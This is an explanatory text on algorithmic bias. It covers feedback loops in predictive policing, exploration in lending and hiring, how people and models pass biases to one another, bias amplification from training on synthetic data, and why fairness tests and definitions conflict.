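In Ensign and colleagues' model of two areas, an area with 60% of the recorded crimes has a 60% chance of getting the next patrol. They want each area's share of patrols to match its share of crime. This is easier to achieve in the model than in reality, because the model's officer is equally good at finding crime in both areas.

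Suppose first that the two areas have the same crime rate, so that each should get half the patrols. The long-run share for area A is then a random draw from a beta distribution, a curve whose shape depends only on the starting numbers of red balls (r) and black balls (b):

relative likelihood of a long-run share x = x^(r − 1) × (1 − x)^(b − 1)

| Starting records in A and B | Average long-run share of patrols for A | Range that covers 95% of outcomes |
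|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 50% | 2.5% to 97.5% |
| 6 and 4 | 60% | 30% to 86% |
| 60 and 40 | 60% | 50% to 69% |

Starting with more records makes the result more predictable but no fairer. If two areas with the same crime rate start with 60 and 40 records, the first area's share stays at 60% on average across many cities. In any one city, chance may widen, shrink or reverse the gap. If the officer instead chose an area each day by tossing a fair coin, the records would gradually show that the crime rates were equal.

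Now suppose a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in area A and 11% in area B. The fair share for A is 10/21, or 47.6%. If x is A's current share of the balls, its expected share of the new balls is:

(0.10 × x) / (0.10 × x + 0.11 × (1 − x))

When A's share of the urn is 50%, its share of the new balls is 47.6%, and when its share of the urn is 40%, its share of the new balls is 37.7%. A's share of the new balls is always smaller than its share of the urn, so its share of the urn keeps drifting down. Ensign and colleagues prove that it eventually reaches zero and every patrol goes to B.

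This drift can be very slow. If each area starts with 100 records and the officer makes one patrol a day, A's expected share would take more than 350 years to fall from 50% to 40%. A larger gap in crime rates speeds this up. So does deleting old records, because each new one then has more influence. Ensign and colleagues simulated both conditions using estimates of drug use in two areas of Oakland, California, where a fair split of patrols was 56.7% to 43.3%. Each record had a 1% chance of being deleted each day. Over 1,000 simulated days, the share of patrols sent to the area with more estimated drug use approached 100%.

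### Adding crimes that residents report

Police also learn about crimes when residents call them, and these calls do not depend on where officers patrol. Let w be the weight that the software gives to reported crimes, and 1 − w the weight it gives to crimes that officers discover. The urn settles where A's share of new records equals its share of existing ones. If a and b are the true crime rates, with b greater than a, A's long-run share of patrols is:

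x = (1 + k)/2 − √( ((1 + k)/2)² − k × s )

Here s is A's fair share, a / (a + b), and k compares the influence of reports with the difference in discovered crime:

k = w × (a + b) / ((1 − w) × (b − a))

With rates of 10% and 11% and equal weights, k = (0.5 × 0.21) / (0.5 × 0.01) = 21. The formula gives x = 11 − √(121 − 10) = 0.464, so area A gets about 46% of patrols instead of its fair share of 48%. If reports have only 5% of the weight, k falls to 1.105 and area A gets 29% of patrols.

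| Weight of residents' reports | Area A's long-run share of patrols |
|---|---|
| 100% | 47.6% (the fair share) |
| 50% | 46.4% |
| 20% | 43.0% |
| 5% | 29.0% |
| 1% | 9.0% |
| 0% | 0% |

Ensign and colleagues stress that reports alone never remove the error completely. But the error is small when reports carry a lot of weight. Even with the larger gap between the two Oakland areas, equal weights would give the busier area about 60% of patrols, when its fair share is 57%. The danger is therefore greatest for offences that people rarely report, such as drug possession, and least for offences such as car theft.

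This conclusion assumes that residents' reports reflect the true crime rate in every area. If people in one area distrust the police and call less often, the software will underestimate crime there, no matter how much weight it gives to reports.

### Correcting for where police went

The urn counts the crimes that officers find but doesn't adjust for how often they patrol each area. Ensign and colleagues correct this by discarding some of the discovered crimes, each with a probability equal to the share of patrols that went to its area.

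Suppose both areas have a 10% crime rate, but A gets 900 patrols and B gets 100. Officers find 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The correction discards 90% of A's recorded crimes and 10% of B's, which leaves nine in each. Survey statisticians have long used a related method that keeps every record but gives less weight to people who were more likely to be in the sample. Weighting would waste less data, since discarding leaves only 18 of the 100 recorded crimes.

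Ensign and colleagues also tested the correction on the published algorithm of PredPol, a company whose software became the most widely used of its kind in the United States. PredPol adapted a model of earthquake aftershocks, in which each recorded crime temporarily raises the predicted rate nearby:

predicted rate = background rate + sum over past crimes of θ × ω × e^(−ω × t)

Here t is the time since a crime, θ sets how strongly one crime raises the forecast, and ω sets how quickly the effect fades. In 300 simulated runs of a year each, the ordinary algorithm's split of patrols varied wildly and did not settle at the true crime rates. With the correction, the split was still noisy but fluctuated around those rates. The correction needs no access to the software's internals because it only filters the data going in.

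The correction assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they patrol. If they search young men in one area and ignore the same behaviour in another, the filtered records will still contain that difference. The correction also requires every area to have some chance of being patrolled. If the software always sends officers to the highest-scoring areas, there will be no discoveries from the others to reweight.

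### The Oakland simulation

*To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) provides part of the evidence for a loop in real police data. It compares Oakland's police records with an estimate of drug use, because nobody measures actual drug crime directly. The estimate combines a national health survey on drug use with a synthetic population, a simulated set of residents that matches the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but some neighbourhoods with mostly non-white and low-income residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas.

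Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's algorithm on the police's drug records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black people at roughly twice the rate of white people, and people of other races at 1.5 times the rate of white people, although estimated drug use was about the same in all three groups. The algorithm's choices did not change the records, so this result involved no feedback.

Lum and Isaac added the feedback in a second simulation. Whenever the algorithm selected a place, they increased the number of crimes recorded there that day by 20% and used the higher count in later forecasts. The algorithm forecast a growing share of crime in the places it had already selected.

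Critics objected that PredPol does not predict drug crime, and that the estimates assumed people use drugs at home, which is not always true. Lum replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the human rights research group HRDAG, that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession and that most drug use takes place indoors. She also pointed out that the feedback result does not depend on the estimates of drug use. It does depend on the 20% increase, which Lum and Isaac assumed rather than measured. The simulation therefore shows what would happen if extra patrols led to extra records, but not how often they do.

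The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) examined forecasts that PredPol had sent to police departments. It found that the software predicted crime more often in poorer neighbourhoods and in those with more Black and Latino residents. The journalists could not establish whether the forecasts had led to particular stops or arrests.

### The Los Angeles trial

Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests*, analysed a field experiment that recorded arrests in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet by 500 feet, to patrol when they had time to spare. An algorithm picked the boxes on randomly chosen days and a human crime analyst picked them on the other days, but the officers did not know which had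 done so. The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles.

The ethnic make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between the analysts' days and the algorithm's days. In the Southwest division, which had the most arrests, 66.4% of the Black, Latino and white people arrested on the analysts' days were Black, compared with 67.3% on the algorithm's days.

Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled when the algorithm chose the locations. Those boxes also had more reported crime, so Brantingham and colleagues compared the number of arrests with the number of crimes.

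| Division | Arrests in analysts' boxes | Arrests in algorithm's boxes | Arrests per 100 crimes, analysts | Arrests per 100 crimes, algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

The trial is good evidence that the algorithm did not greatly change who was arrested across a whole division. It is much weaker evidence about arrests in the boxes, which accounted for under 8% of Southwest's arrests even on days when the algorithm was used. Black people's share of arrests in Southwest's boxes was 70% under the analysts and 76% under the algorithm. With so few arrests, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about four percentage points to a rise of 17.

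The trial also could not show whether policing was biased to begin with, because it compared an algorithm with analysts, and both could have sent officers to the same over-policed neighbourhoods. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge this and add that arrests may not reflect stops and searches.

The trial was also poorly suited to detecting a feedback loop. It randomized days rather than areas, so a crime recorded on one kind of day could influence forecasts for the other. Any loop that built up over months would have affected both sides of the comparison. The forecasts also relied on property crimes reported by victims, for which the urn model predicts little runaway feedback. The trial therefore doesn't contradict the Oakland simulation, which used drug crime. Brantingham and colleagues write that "pessimism may be warranted" if such software uses arrests or crimes that officers have discretion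 to pursue.

PredPol's founders conducted the study (The Markup, 2021), so an independent replication would be useful. But the small numbers and the choice of comparison would limit the findings no matter who did the analysis.

### Where police still use these systems

Standalone predictive policing products have become much less common in the United States, according to a July 2026 overview by the R Street Institute, an American think tank. Los Angeles dropped PredPol, later renamed Geolitica, in 2020, and Santa Cruz, where the company began, banned predictive policing the same year. An analysis of about 23,600 of the company's forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, found that they almost never matched a reported crime.

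The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023) reports that Geolitica was shutting down and that its customers were moving to SoundThinking, a larger police technology company. SoundThinking said it had not bought Geolitica's crime prediction code, but it already owned a rival product, HunchLab. The R Street Institute finds that SoundThinking now includes prediction in a wider set of tools, which makes the use of prediction harder to track.

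Place-based forecasting has more official support in Britain. Amnesty International UK reported in February 2025 that at least 33 British police forces had used some kind of crime prediction, 32 of them for places. The UK government announced in August 2025 that it wanted an AI crime map to cover England and Wales by 2030. In April 2026 it said it had given police maps of knife-crime hotspots as small as 0.1 square kilometres, along with money for extra patrols and other measures in 27 force areas. The risk of a feedback loop depends on which incidents such maps include, because victims and hospitals report many stabbings, but police usually find a concealed knife only if they search someone.

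*Fighting Pre-Crime* (2026) lists Argentina and Germany among the countries where police still buy predictive systems. The European Union's AI Act bans using profiling to predict that a person will offend, but the ban does not cover forecasts about places.

### Exploration in lending and hiring

Ensign and colleagues name lending and hiring as examples of the same problem. Suppose a lender earns $100 on each repaid loan and loses $400 on each default, so it breaks even if 80% of customers repay. People who recently moved to the country would repay 85% of the time, but the lender has made only ten loans to them, and seven were repaid. It estimates a repayment rate of 70% and stops lending to them, so it never sees the repayments that would show its estimate was too low.

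If all ten had repaid, the lender would have overestimated the repayment rate, but it would have kept lending and gradually learned that the true rate was 85%. Because the lender only sees repayment on loans it makes, it is more likely to keep underestimating a group than to keep overestimating it. Small groups are especially likely to be underestimated this way because their early results depend more on luck. With a true rate of 85%, the chance that seven or fewer of ten borrowers repay is 18%. With 1,000 early loans, the chance of an observed rate below 80% is almost zero.

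One remedy is exploration, which means accepting some cases at random to learn from them. If 2,000 recent arrivals apply each year, the lender could approve 100 of them (5%) by lottery. When it combines these loans with its other records, it should count each one 20 times, since each represents 20 similar applicants. The correction for patrols uses the same principle.

The cost depends on the true repayment rate. If it is 85%, the 100 loans earn an average of $2,500, and lending to all 2,000 applicants would earn $50,000 a year. But 85 repayments out of 100 would leave a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so the lender might need 400 loans to be confident that the rate is above 80%. If the true rate is only 70%, the first 100 loans lose $5,000 on average, and about 30 borrowers default, which may damage their credit records. A lottery also treats applicants with identical files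 differently, and a rejected applicant may reasonably object.

Employers can explore more cheaply by interviewing a random sample of low-scoring applicants than by hiring them. In the earlier hiring example, the company might have learned from interviews that many applicants with career breaks had spent the time on training. But an interview provides only another manager's opinion, so the company would have to hire some of the rejected applicants to find out how well they would have done the job.

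## How people and models learn bias from one another

The choices of a lender or a police force affect which outcomes its software can learn from. Some systems also change people's judgments. If those people's later answers become training data, a bias can pass from people to a model and back.

### From people to a network and back

Glickman and Sharot's *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* studies this path using the face arrays described earlier, each of which showed 12 faces for half a second. People called 53% of evenly balanced arrays "more sad", and the network trained on their answers called 65% of them "more sad".

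Glickman and Sharot suspected that the network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were noisy. They tested this with two artificial sets of labels that had the same three-point bias but very different accuracy.

| Training labels | Correct labels | Tilt toward "more sad" in the labels | Tilt in the network's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 100% | 0 points | 1 point |
| Correct labels with 3% switched | 97% | 3 points | 3 points |
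| People's answers | 63% | 3 points | 15 points |
| Random labels with a slight tilt | 50% | 3 points | 50 points |

When nearly all the labels were correct, the network reproduced their bias exactly. When the labels were random, it output "more sad" every time, like the earlier program that always output the majority answer.

Fifty new people then judged arrays alone and chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time. Next they judged 300 more arrays in six blocks. For each array they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could change their own. When the network's answer differed from theirs, they changed it 33% of the time.

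Participants' first answers also shifted toward "more sad", even though they gave them before seeing the network's answer for the same array. The share of "more sad" answers rose from 50.7% in the first block to 61.4% in the last, so people had learned a general bias and were not just copying individual answers.

Glickman and Sharot repeated the chain with people instead of the network. A group that had studied the original participants' answers chose "more sad" 54.8% of the time, not significantly different from 53%. People who then worked with that group's answers showed no significant drift.

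Two further groups received false information about whose answers they were seeing.

| Real source of the answers | What participants believed | Changed their answer after a disagreement | "More sad" in the last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 33% | 61.4% |
| Network | Another person | 17% | 55.3% |
| People | AI | 32% | 54.6% |
| People | Another person | 11% | No significant drift |

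Whether participants changed an answer depended much more on what they believed the source was than on what it actually was. The drift therefore came partly from the network's stronger bias and partly from people's greater deference to AI.

The experiment covers only one round of the feedback loop. Glickman and Sharot didn't train a second network on the drifted answers, so it's unclear whether the bias would have kept growing or levelled off.

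### Accurate systems and biased pictures

In another of their experiments, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots travelled from left to right. They worked with three simple programs. One was always right, one overestimated by about 25 points, and one made errors just as large but in both directions.

After people worked with the biased program, their own estimates were 2.7 points too high on average, up from 0.6. The accurate program reduced their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5, and the noisy one had no significant effect. Longer exposure strengthened both effects. In separate groups that worked with only one program for five blocks, the biased program produced a bias of 5.0 points and the accurate one reduced errors by 3.6 points. People thought the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one, but the two effects were equally large.

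Glickman and Sharot also tested a real product, Stable Diffusion. When they prompted it for photographs of a financial manager, 85% of the images showed white men, though men of all ethnicities hold only 44.3% of these jobs in the United States. Participants repeatedly chose which of six people, a man and a woman from each of three ethnic groups, was most likely to be a financial manager. They then viewed sets of three generated images for 1.5 seconds each and made the choices again. White men's share of the choices rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the share did not change significantly (28.4% before and 27.3% after).

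Participants knew that the pictures were supposed to show financial managers, so some may have treated them as evidence of what managers look like. That inference would be reasonable, although the pictures were misleading. The experiment measured choices soon after people saw the images, and Glickman and Sharot leave open how long the effect lasts.

### Advice that strengthens or reverses a stereotype

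If people adopt a system's leanings, a system that leans against a stereotype should weaken it. Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025), in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, tested this in four experiments with 782 people. Participants looked at photographs of strangers and picked the character traits that best matched their first impressions. Earlier volunteers had rated each trait on a five-point scale from typically female to typically male, which gives a simple measure:

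bias = (average rating of the traits chosen for men) − (average rating of the traits chosen for women)

Every group's initial judgments leaned toward gender stereotypes. Participants then judged new faces with advice they believed came from an AI. In the first two experiments, the researchers scripted the advice, which consisted of two highlighted traits. In the other two, GPT-3.5 wrote short character descriptions based on traits the researchers chose. Advice that matched the stereotypes increased people's bias, while advice that contradicted the stereotypes reversed it.

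The table shows how much of the advice's bias appeared in people's choices. For the challenging advice, the figures measure bias in the reverse direction.

| Advice | Reinforcing stereotypes | Challenging stereotypes |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted traits | 37% | 21% |
| Highlighted traits, repeated with new people | 46% | 29% |
| GPT-3.5 descriptions told to use the exact trait words | 51% | 45% |
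| GPT-3.5 descriptions with freer wording | 51% | 40% |

The difference between reinforcing and challenging advice was significant only for the highlighted traits. Allan and colleagues conclude that challenging advice spreads less well, and they found that people resisted it only when judging men. But these percentages measure people's final leaning rather than how far the advice moved them. Suppose people's original leaning equalled 8% of the bias in the advice, and both kinds of advice moved them equally, by 29% in the direction advised. The results would be 37% for reinforcing advice and 21% for challenging advice, as in the first experiment.

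Neutral descriptions eliminated the measurable bias when GPT-3.5 had to use the exact trait words. When it could write more freely, some measurable bias remained, so neutral output doesn't guarantee neutral decisions.

The advice stayed on the screen while people chose, so the study measures how far they accepted it. Unlike the face experiment, it doesn't show whether they learned a bias that would affect later judgements made without advice.

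### When models train on model output

Bias can also pass from one model to another without influencing people first. Developers often train models on synthetic data, and they may also accidentally collect AI-generated text and images from the web. Researchers have mostly worried that this leads to model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on generated data lose information about rare cases and perform worse.

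Chance alone can cause such losses. Suppose 2% of nurses' biographies mention an earlier career in the army, and each new model learns from 100 biographies written by the previous one. The probability that none of the 100 mentions the army is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. If that happens, later models in the chain cannot relearn the detail from their training data.

This process has no consistent direction, since chance can also make a rare detail more common. A bias can grow without such accidents if each model slightly exaggerates the pattern in its training data. *Bias Amplification* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-2's political leaning moved steadily to the right when the model was repeatedly trained on its own text. The bias kept growing even when the researchers limited model collapse, and the two problems appeared to involve different groups of artificial neurons.

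### Five rounds of generated biographies

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) studied gender bias in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion adjustable numbers. They first trained it on 27,752 human-written biographies, divided equally among 28 professions. They then used the model to generate new biographies, trained it on those, and repeated the process for five rounds.

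In the "seeded" version, the model was given the opening of a real biography and wrote the rest, so people had written almost half of the resulting text. In the "few-shot" version, it was given three complete examples and wrote a whole biography. The researchers also varied the starting point for training. In recursive training, each round continued from the previous round's model, while in the other version each round started afresh and used the previous model only to supply the biographies.

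To measure bias, they showed the model real biographies and made it choose between the person's profession and a similar one, such as nurse or physician. They compared its accuracy for men and women in each profession:

gender gap = √(average over professions of (accuracy for men − accuracy for women)²)

The table also includes a four-option general knowledge test, on which guessing would score about 25%. The stereotype score is the percentage of sentence pairs in which the model gave the more stereotyped sentence a higher probability.

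| Training | Gender gap | General knowledge | Stereotype score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human biographies, first round | 13.2 | 42.1% | 57.8% |
| Human biographies only, last round | 12.6 | 34.6% | Not given |
| Seeded, recursive | 19.4 | 32.1% | 55.6% |
| Few-shot, recursive | 13.5 | 24.6% | 58.8% |
| Seeded, starting afresh | 17.9 | 39.1% | 56.3% |
| Few-shot, starting afresh | 18.9 | 37.3% | 61.6% |

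The best evidence that synthetic data mattered is that repeated training on human-written biographies left the gender gap almost unchanged, while three of the four synthetic conditions ended with a clearly larger gap. In the seeded recursive condition, another measure of gender bias doubled from 0.51 to 1.02, although the stereotype score ended slightly below where it started.

In the few-shot recursive condition, the gap rose to 18.8 by the second round and then fell back. By the end, the model scored no better than chance on the general test and was worse at recognising professions. The gap may therefore have shrunk because the model was failing rather than because it had become fairer.

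The measure squares each difference, so a few professions strongly affect it. In the seeded recursive condition, the gap in recognition favouring male attorneys over female ones grew from 20.5 to 49.0 percentage points, and the gap favouring female nurses over male ones grew from 8.8 to 42.8. Without these two professions, the overall gap would have risen only from 13.0 to 15.6.

Proskurina and colleagues argue that bias grows before the usual signs of collapse appear. One such sign is a rise in perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. In the seeded recursive condition, perplexity fell from 16.1 to 10.6 as the bias grew. But the researchers measured it on each round's own training data, so the drop may only mean that the generated text had become more predictable.

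The general knowledge scores partly support the claim. They barely changed in the first seeded round, while the gap rose to 15.8 in recursive training and 17.5 when training started afresh. However, the gap's largest increase in recursive training came in the fourth round, after the knowledge score had fallen by more than six points. Much of that drop probably came from repeated training on short biographies, since the model trained only on human text also lost 7.6 points.

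### Studies that found no steady growth

Results for image models are less consistent. In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) replaced a growing share of the photographs in two datasets, up to 100%, with Stable Diffusion images made from the same captions. They then trained new models to match images with text and to write captions.

As the share of generated images grew, the gap in search accuracy between age groups widened, a gap between men and women narrowed, and a gap between lighter and darker skin stayed the same. About half of the comparisons showed no clear trend. In one captioning model, a measure of skin-tone bias rose from 1.1 to 3.1.

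Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, the real photographs were already so unbalanced that the generated images may have added little new bias. In a sample from one dataset, 3,166 images showed people with lighter skin and 318 showed people with darker skin. Second, Stable Diffusion blurred many faces, which could have made it harder for models to learn anything about gender or age. Better image generators would remove that obstacle.

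This study replaced the photographs only once and did not use the new models to generate another dataset. *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations* (2024) followed image classifiers over several generations and also found mixed results, which depended on the dataset, the type of model and the quality of the generator.

Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*, tested whether bias settles at a level typical of the model. They gave Google's small Gemma-2-2b model 50 instructions, such as a request to describe a nurse's responsibilities. They had the model write five new instructions from each, then repeated this twice more without retraining it. In the least biased set, the share of instructions with a strong gender association rose from 8.0% to 10.9%. In the most biased set, it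 fell from 27.3% to 20.3%.

The values moved closer together, but three rounds are too few to show that they would meet. In the middle set, the share of strongly gendered instructions fell from 18.0% to 13.4%, but stereotyped pairings of pronouns and jobs rose from 46.7% to 57.9%.

Kattamuri and colleagues recommend adding a gender-swapped copy of each gendered instruction, such as one about a male nurse. This reduced bias by 91% in a simple classifier trained on the text. But without the swaps, the classifier's bias score was highest for the least biased starting set, so it's unclear how well the test measures unfairness.

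### What human data in the mix does

According to *Data Feedback Loops* (2022), bias grows less when models accurately reproduce the proportions in their training data and when people label a larger share of the examples. To see how these two conditions interact, suppose 60% of human answers to a question are "yes". Each new model learns the proportions in its data perfectly, but developers generate its answers at a temperature of 0.7, which favours the majority answer. They then mix those answers with human ones to train the next model.

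| Human share of each round's data | "Yes" after five rounds | "Yes" in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92% | 100% |
| 10% | 84% | 94% |
| 25% | 75% | 83% |
| 50% | 65% | 66% |
| 100% | 60% | 60% |

A small amount of human data prevents complete uniformity but still allows a large tilt toward the majority. At a temperature of 1, the share would stay at 60% in every row, because the model would no longer exaggerate the majority. Human data also can't correct a bias it already contains. If the share should be 50%, even the figure in the last row is too high.

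Research on model collapse likewise finds that how developers combine data matters. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), errors levelled off when synthetic data accumulated alongside the original human data, but models collapsed when new synthetic data replaced the old data each time. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) notes that the human share still shrinks toward zero as data accumulate, so preventing collapse doesn't always require a fixed minimum share of human data. But *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) proves for a simplified model that mixing in synthetic data generally does lasting damage unless the synthetic share becomes negligible.

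These results conflict less than they seem. A model's errors can stop growing but remain larger than if it had been trained only on human data, and researchers disagree about whether to call that collapse.

New human data may help more than keeping one old batch. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) derives a minimum weight for newly collected data that prevents collapse in the settings it studies. But in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023) trained language models on logical expressions and found that the output stayed correct but became less varied. Fresh data slowed this loss of variety but did not stop it.

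Chen and colleagues' results for image captions suggest that even a modest amount of real data can protect quality. One model's score on a standard quality measure fell only from 105.0 to 102.4 when generated images replaced 80% of the photographs, but it fell to 84.6 when they replaced all of them.

Most of this research measures errors or variety, but keeping errors low and variety high may not prevent bias. An earlier draft of *Bias Amplification* concluded that accumulating data effectively limited both collapse and political bias in GPT-2, but the later version found that bias still grew.

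### From the laboratory to practice

The biography experiment shows that synthetic data can increase gender bias under controlled conditions, but its numbers can't predict what will happen to a large commercial model. Proskurina and colleagues used a very small model, one kind of text and full rounds of training on new output. Developers can mix many sources, filter generated text and use a different model to write it. These choices could weaken or strengthen the effect. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model trained on another model's output can acquire a caricature of its biases.

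User behaviour can also reinforce a model's bias, an effect the biography experiment leaves out. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, note that if a model keeps serving one group badly, its developer will collect fewer queries from that group, which would leave less data for improving later versions.

*Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) says researchers lack studies linking imbalances in data to a model's final bias across every stage of training. Small experiments can identify possible causes, but they can't fill this gap. The paper also leaves open whether synthetic data compounds bias or merely makes it harder to detect.

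The direction of these effects on people probably carries over to real use more reliably than their size. Several experiments by two research groups found that biased output shifted judgements, both with real Stable Diffusion images and with scripted advice. But participants saw the same bias repeatedly in a short session, with little at stake. A recruiter or doctor has other information and may discover mistakes later. They may also use a system for years, however, and the face experiment suggests that a bias can grow with repeated exposure.

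If these effects last outside the laboratory, keeping human data in the training data will offer less protection, because people's answers will already reflect the systems they use. Records from before those systems would avoid this problem, but they would preserve older biases and gradually go out of date.

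## Why tests before release miss these biases

If biased systems can change their users' judgement, it is best to find the bias before release. Developers usually test a model by setting aside part of their data during training and checking how well the model predicts it. This measures average accuracy well, but a biased model can still pass.

### Too many groups and too few people

A bias may affect only people with a particular combination of attributes, such as older women from one ethnic group. Six attributes with three values each produce 3⁶ = 729 combinations. A test set of 10,000 people would average fewer than 14 people per combination.

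Checking one attribute at a time is not enough. Suppose a test covers four equally large groups of people without the predicted trait, and the system wrongly flags these shares of them:

| | Ethnic group A | Ethnic group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0% | 20% | 10% |
| Men | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| Both | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The false positive rate is 10% for women, men, group A and group B, yet all the false positives are men in group A or women in group B.

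Small differences also take a lot of data to detect. If p₁ and p₂ are two groups' false positive rates, a standard formula gives the number of people a test needs from each group:

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). Telling a rate of 10% from one of 12% takes about 3,800 people per group, counting only people without the predicted trait. If a group makes up 1% of such people, a random sample of them needs about 210,000 people, rather than the 380,000 it would take to include 3,800 of the group's members, because the comparison group is so large. Few organisations have that many cases with known outcomes before release.

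Testers can reduce the total to 7,600 by recruiting equal numbers from both groups, if they know who belongs to which. Large gaps can be found with far fewer people, and telling 10% from 20% takes only about 200 per group.

Testing many groups also creates false alarms. If there were no real bias, about 36 of 729 comparisons would still show a difference by chance. The simplest correction is to require stronger evidence from each comparison, which raises the number of people needed per group from 3,800 to about 11,400.

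Pooling data gives larger samples but can hide bias. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied about 4.2 million real applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. One company, pymetrics, screened all the applicants using online games. The researchers applied the "four-fifths rule" from US employment guidance, under which a group's selection rate deserves scrutiny if it is less than 80% of the highest group's rate and the difference is statistically significant.

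Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. But when Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately, 10.6% of those with enough data failed the rule for Black applicants, and these positions received 25.9% of Black applicants' applications. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions failed and received 14.7% of applications.

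*Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports Bana's example of how tests can miss bias. A model might select too many people from one group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs, so the averages across jobs look balanced.

Small groups were also a problem in the study. About 60% of applicants had no race on record, and only 772 positions had at least 30 applicants who identified as Black. The share of positions that failed for Black applicants was 10.6% with a correction for multiple comparisons and 17.6% without it.

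### When definitions of fairness conflict

Even with unlimited data, testers must decide which measure should be equal across groups. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, the court risk score, wrongly rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Its developer replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both claims could be true, and that such conflicts are unavoidable when base rates differ between groups.

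The proof uses only counting. In a group of N people, let p be the share who have the trait (the base rate), m the share of those people whom the tool misses, and v the share of flagged people who have the trait (the precision).

1. N × p people have the trait, and the tool flags N × p × (1 − m) of them.
2. Wrong flags and correct flags occur in the ratio (1 − v) to v, so the tool wrongly flags N × p × (1 − m) × (1 − v) / v people.
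3. Dividing by N × (1 − p), the number of people without the trait, gives the false positive rate:

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × (1 − m)

If a tool has the same precision and misses the same share of positive cases in two groups with different base rates, its false positive rates must differ between the groups. Suppose a tool has a precision of 60% and misses 30% of reoffenders in each of two groups of 1,000 people.

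| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders (base rate) | 500 (50%) | 300 (30%) |
| Reoffenders flagged | 350 | 210 |
| Other people flagged | 233 | 140 |
| False positive rate | 47% (233 of 500) | 20% (140 of 700) |

The tool could lower group A's rate to 20% without losing precision, but only by missing 70% of the group's reoffenders.

In the COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If COMPAS had been equally precise for both groups and had missed the same share of reoffenders in each, Chouldechova's formula would give a false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The real gap was wider because COMPAS missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders. The formula takes the recorded reoffending rates as given, so it cannot show how much of the difference between them reflects policing.

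Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- People who have the trait get the same average score in both groups.
- People who do not have the trait get the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the scores predict perfectly. To see why, let x be the average score of people with the trait and y the average score of everyone else. Calibrated scores in a group add up to the number of people who have the trait, so:

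p = p × x + (1 − p) × y

which means that p / (1 − p) = y / (1 − x)

If x and y are the same in both groups, the base rate p must be the same too, unless prediction is perfect. In that case x is 1 and y is 0, so the first equation holds for any base rate. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that the result applies equally to human decision-makers.

### Replies to the impossibility results

One reply is that near-equality is good enough. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) shows that if testers allow a small margin of error, many models come close to equal precision, false positive rates and shares of cases missed, even when base rates differ moderately. Suppose the base rates are 50% in one group and 40% in another. A tool with 80% precision that misses 20% of cases in both groups has false positive rates of 20% and 13%. If the tool instead has 82% precision and misses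 22% of cases in the first group, and has 78% precision and misses 18% in the second, the false positive rates are 17% and 15%. No gap between the groups is then larger than four percentage points.

This works less well when predictions are poor and base rates are far apart. In the example with base rates of 50% and 30%, the same adjustments would still leave a 19-point gap between the false positive rates. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that as the allowed margin shrinks toward zero, the data must approach equal base rates or perfect prediction. But *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites tests on 18 real datasets in which the practical trade-off was often smaller than the theorems imply.

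Another reply is to apply the conditions to different outputs. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) requires the scores to be calibrated and the decisions based on them to have equal error rates. This avoids the contradiction, but Chouldechova's formula still applies to the decisions, so a positive decision will be correct more often for one group than for the other.

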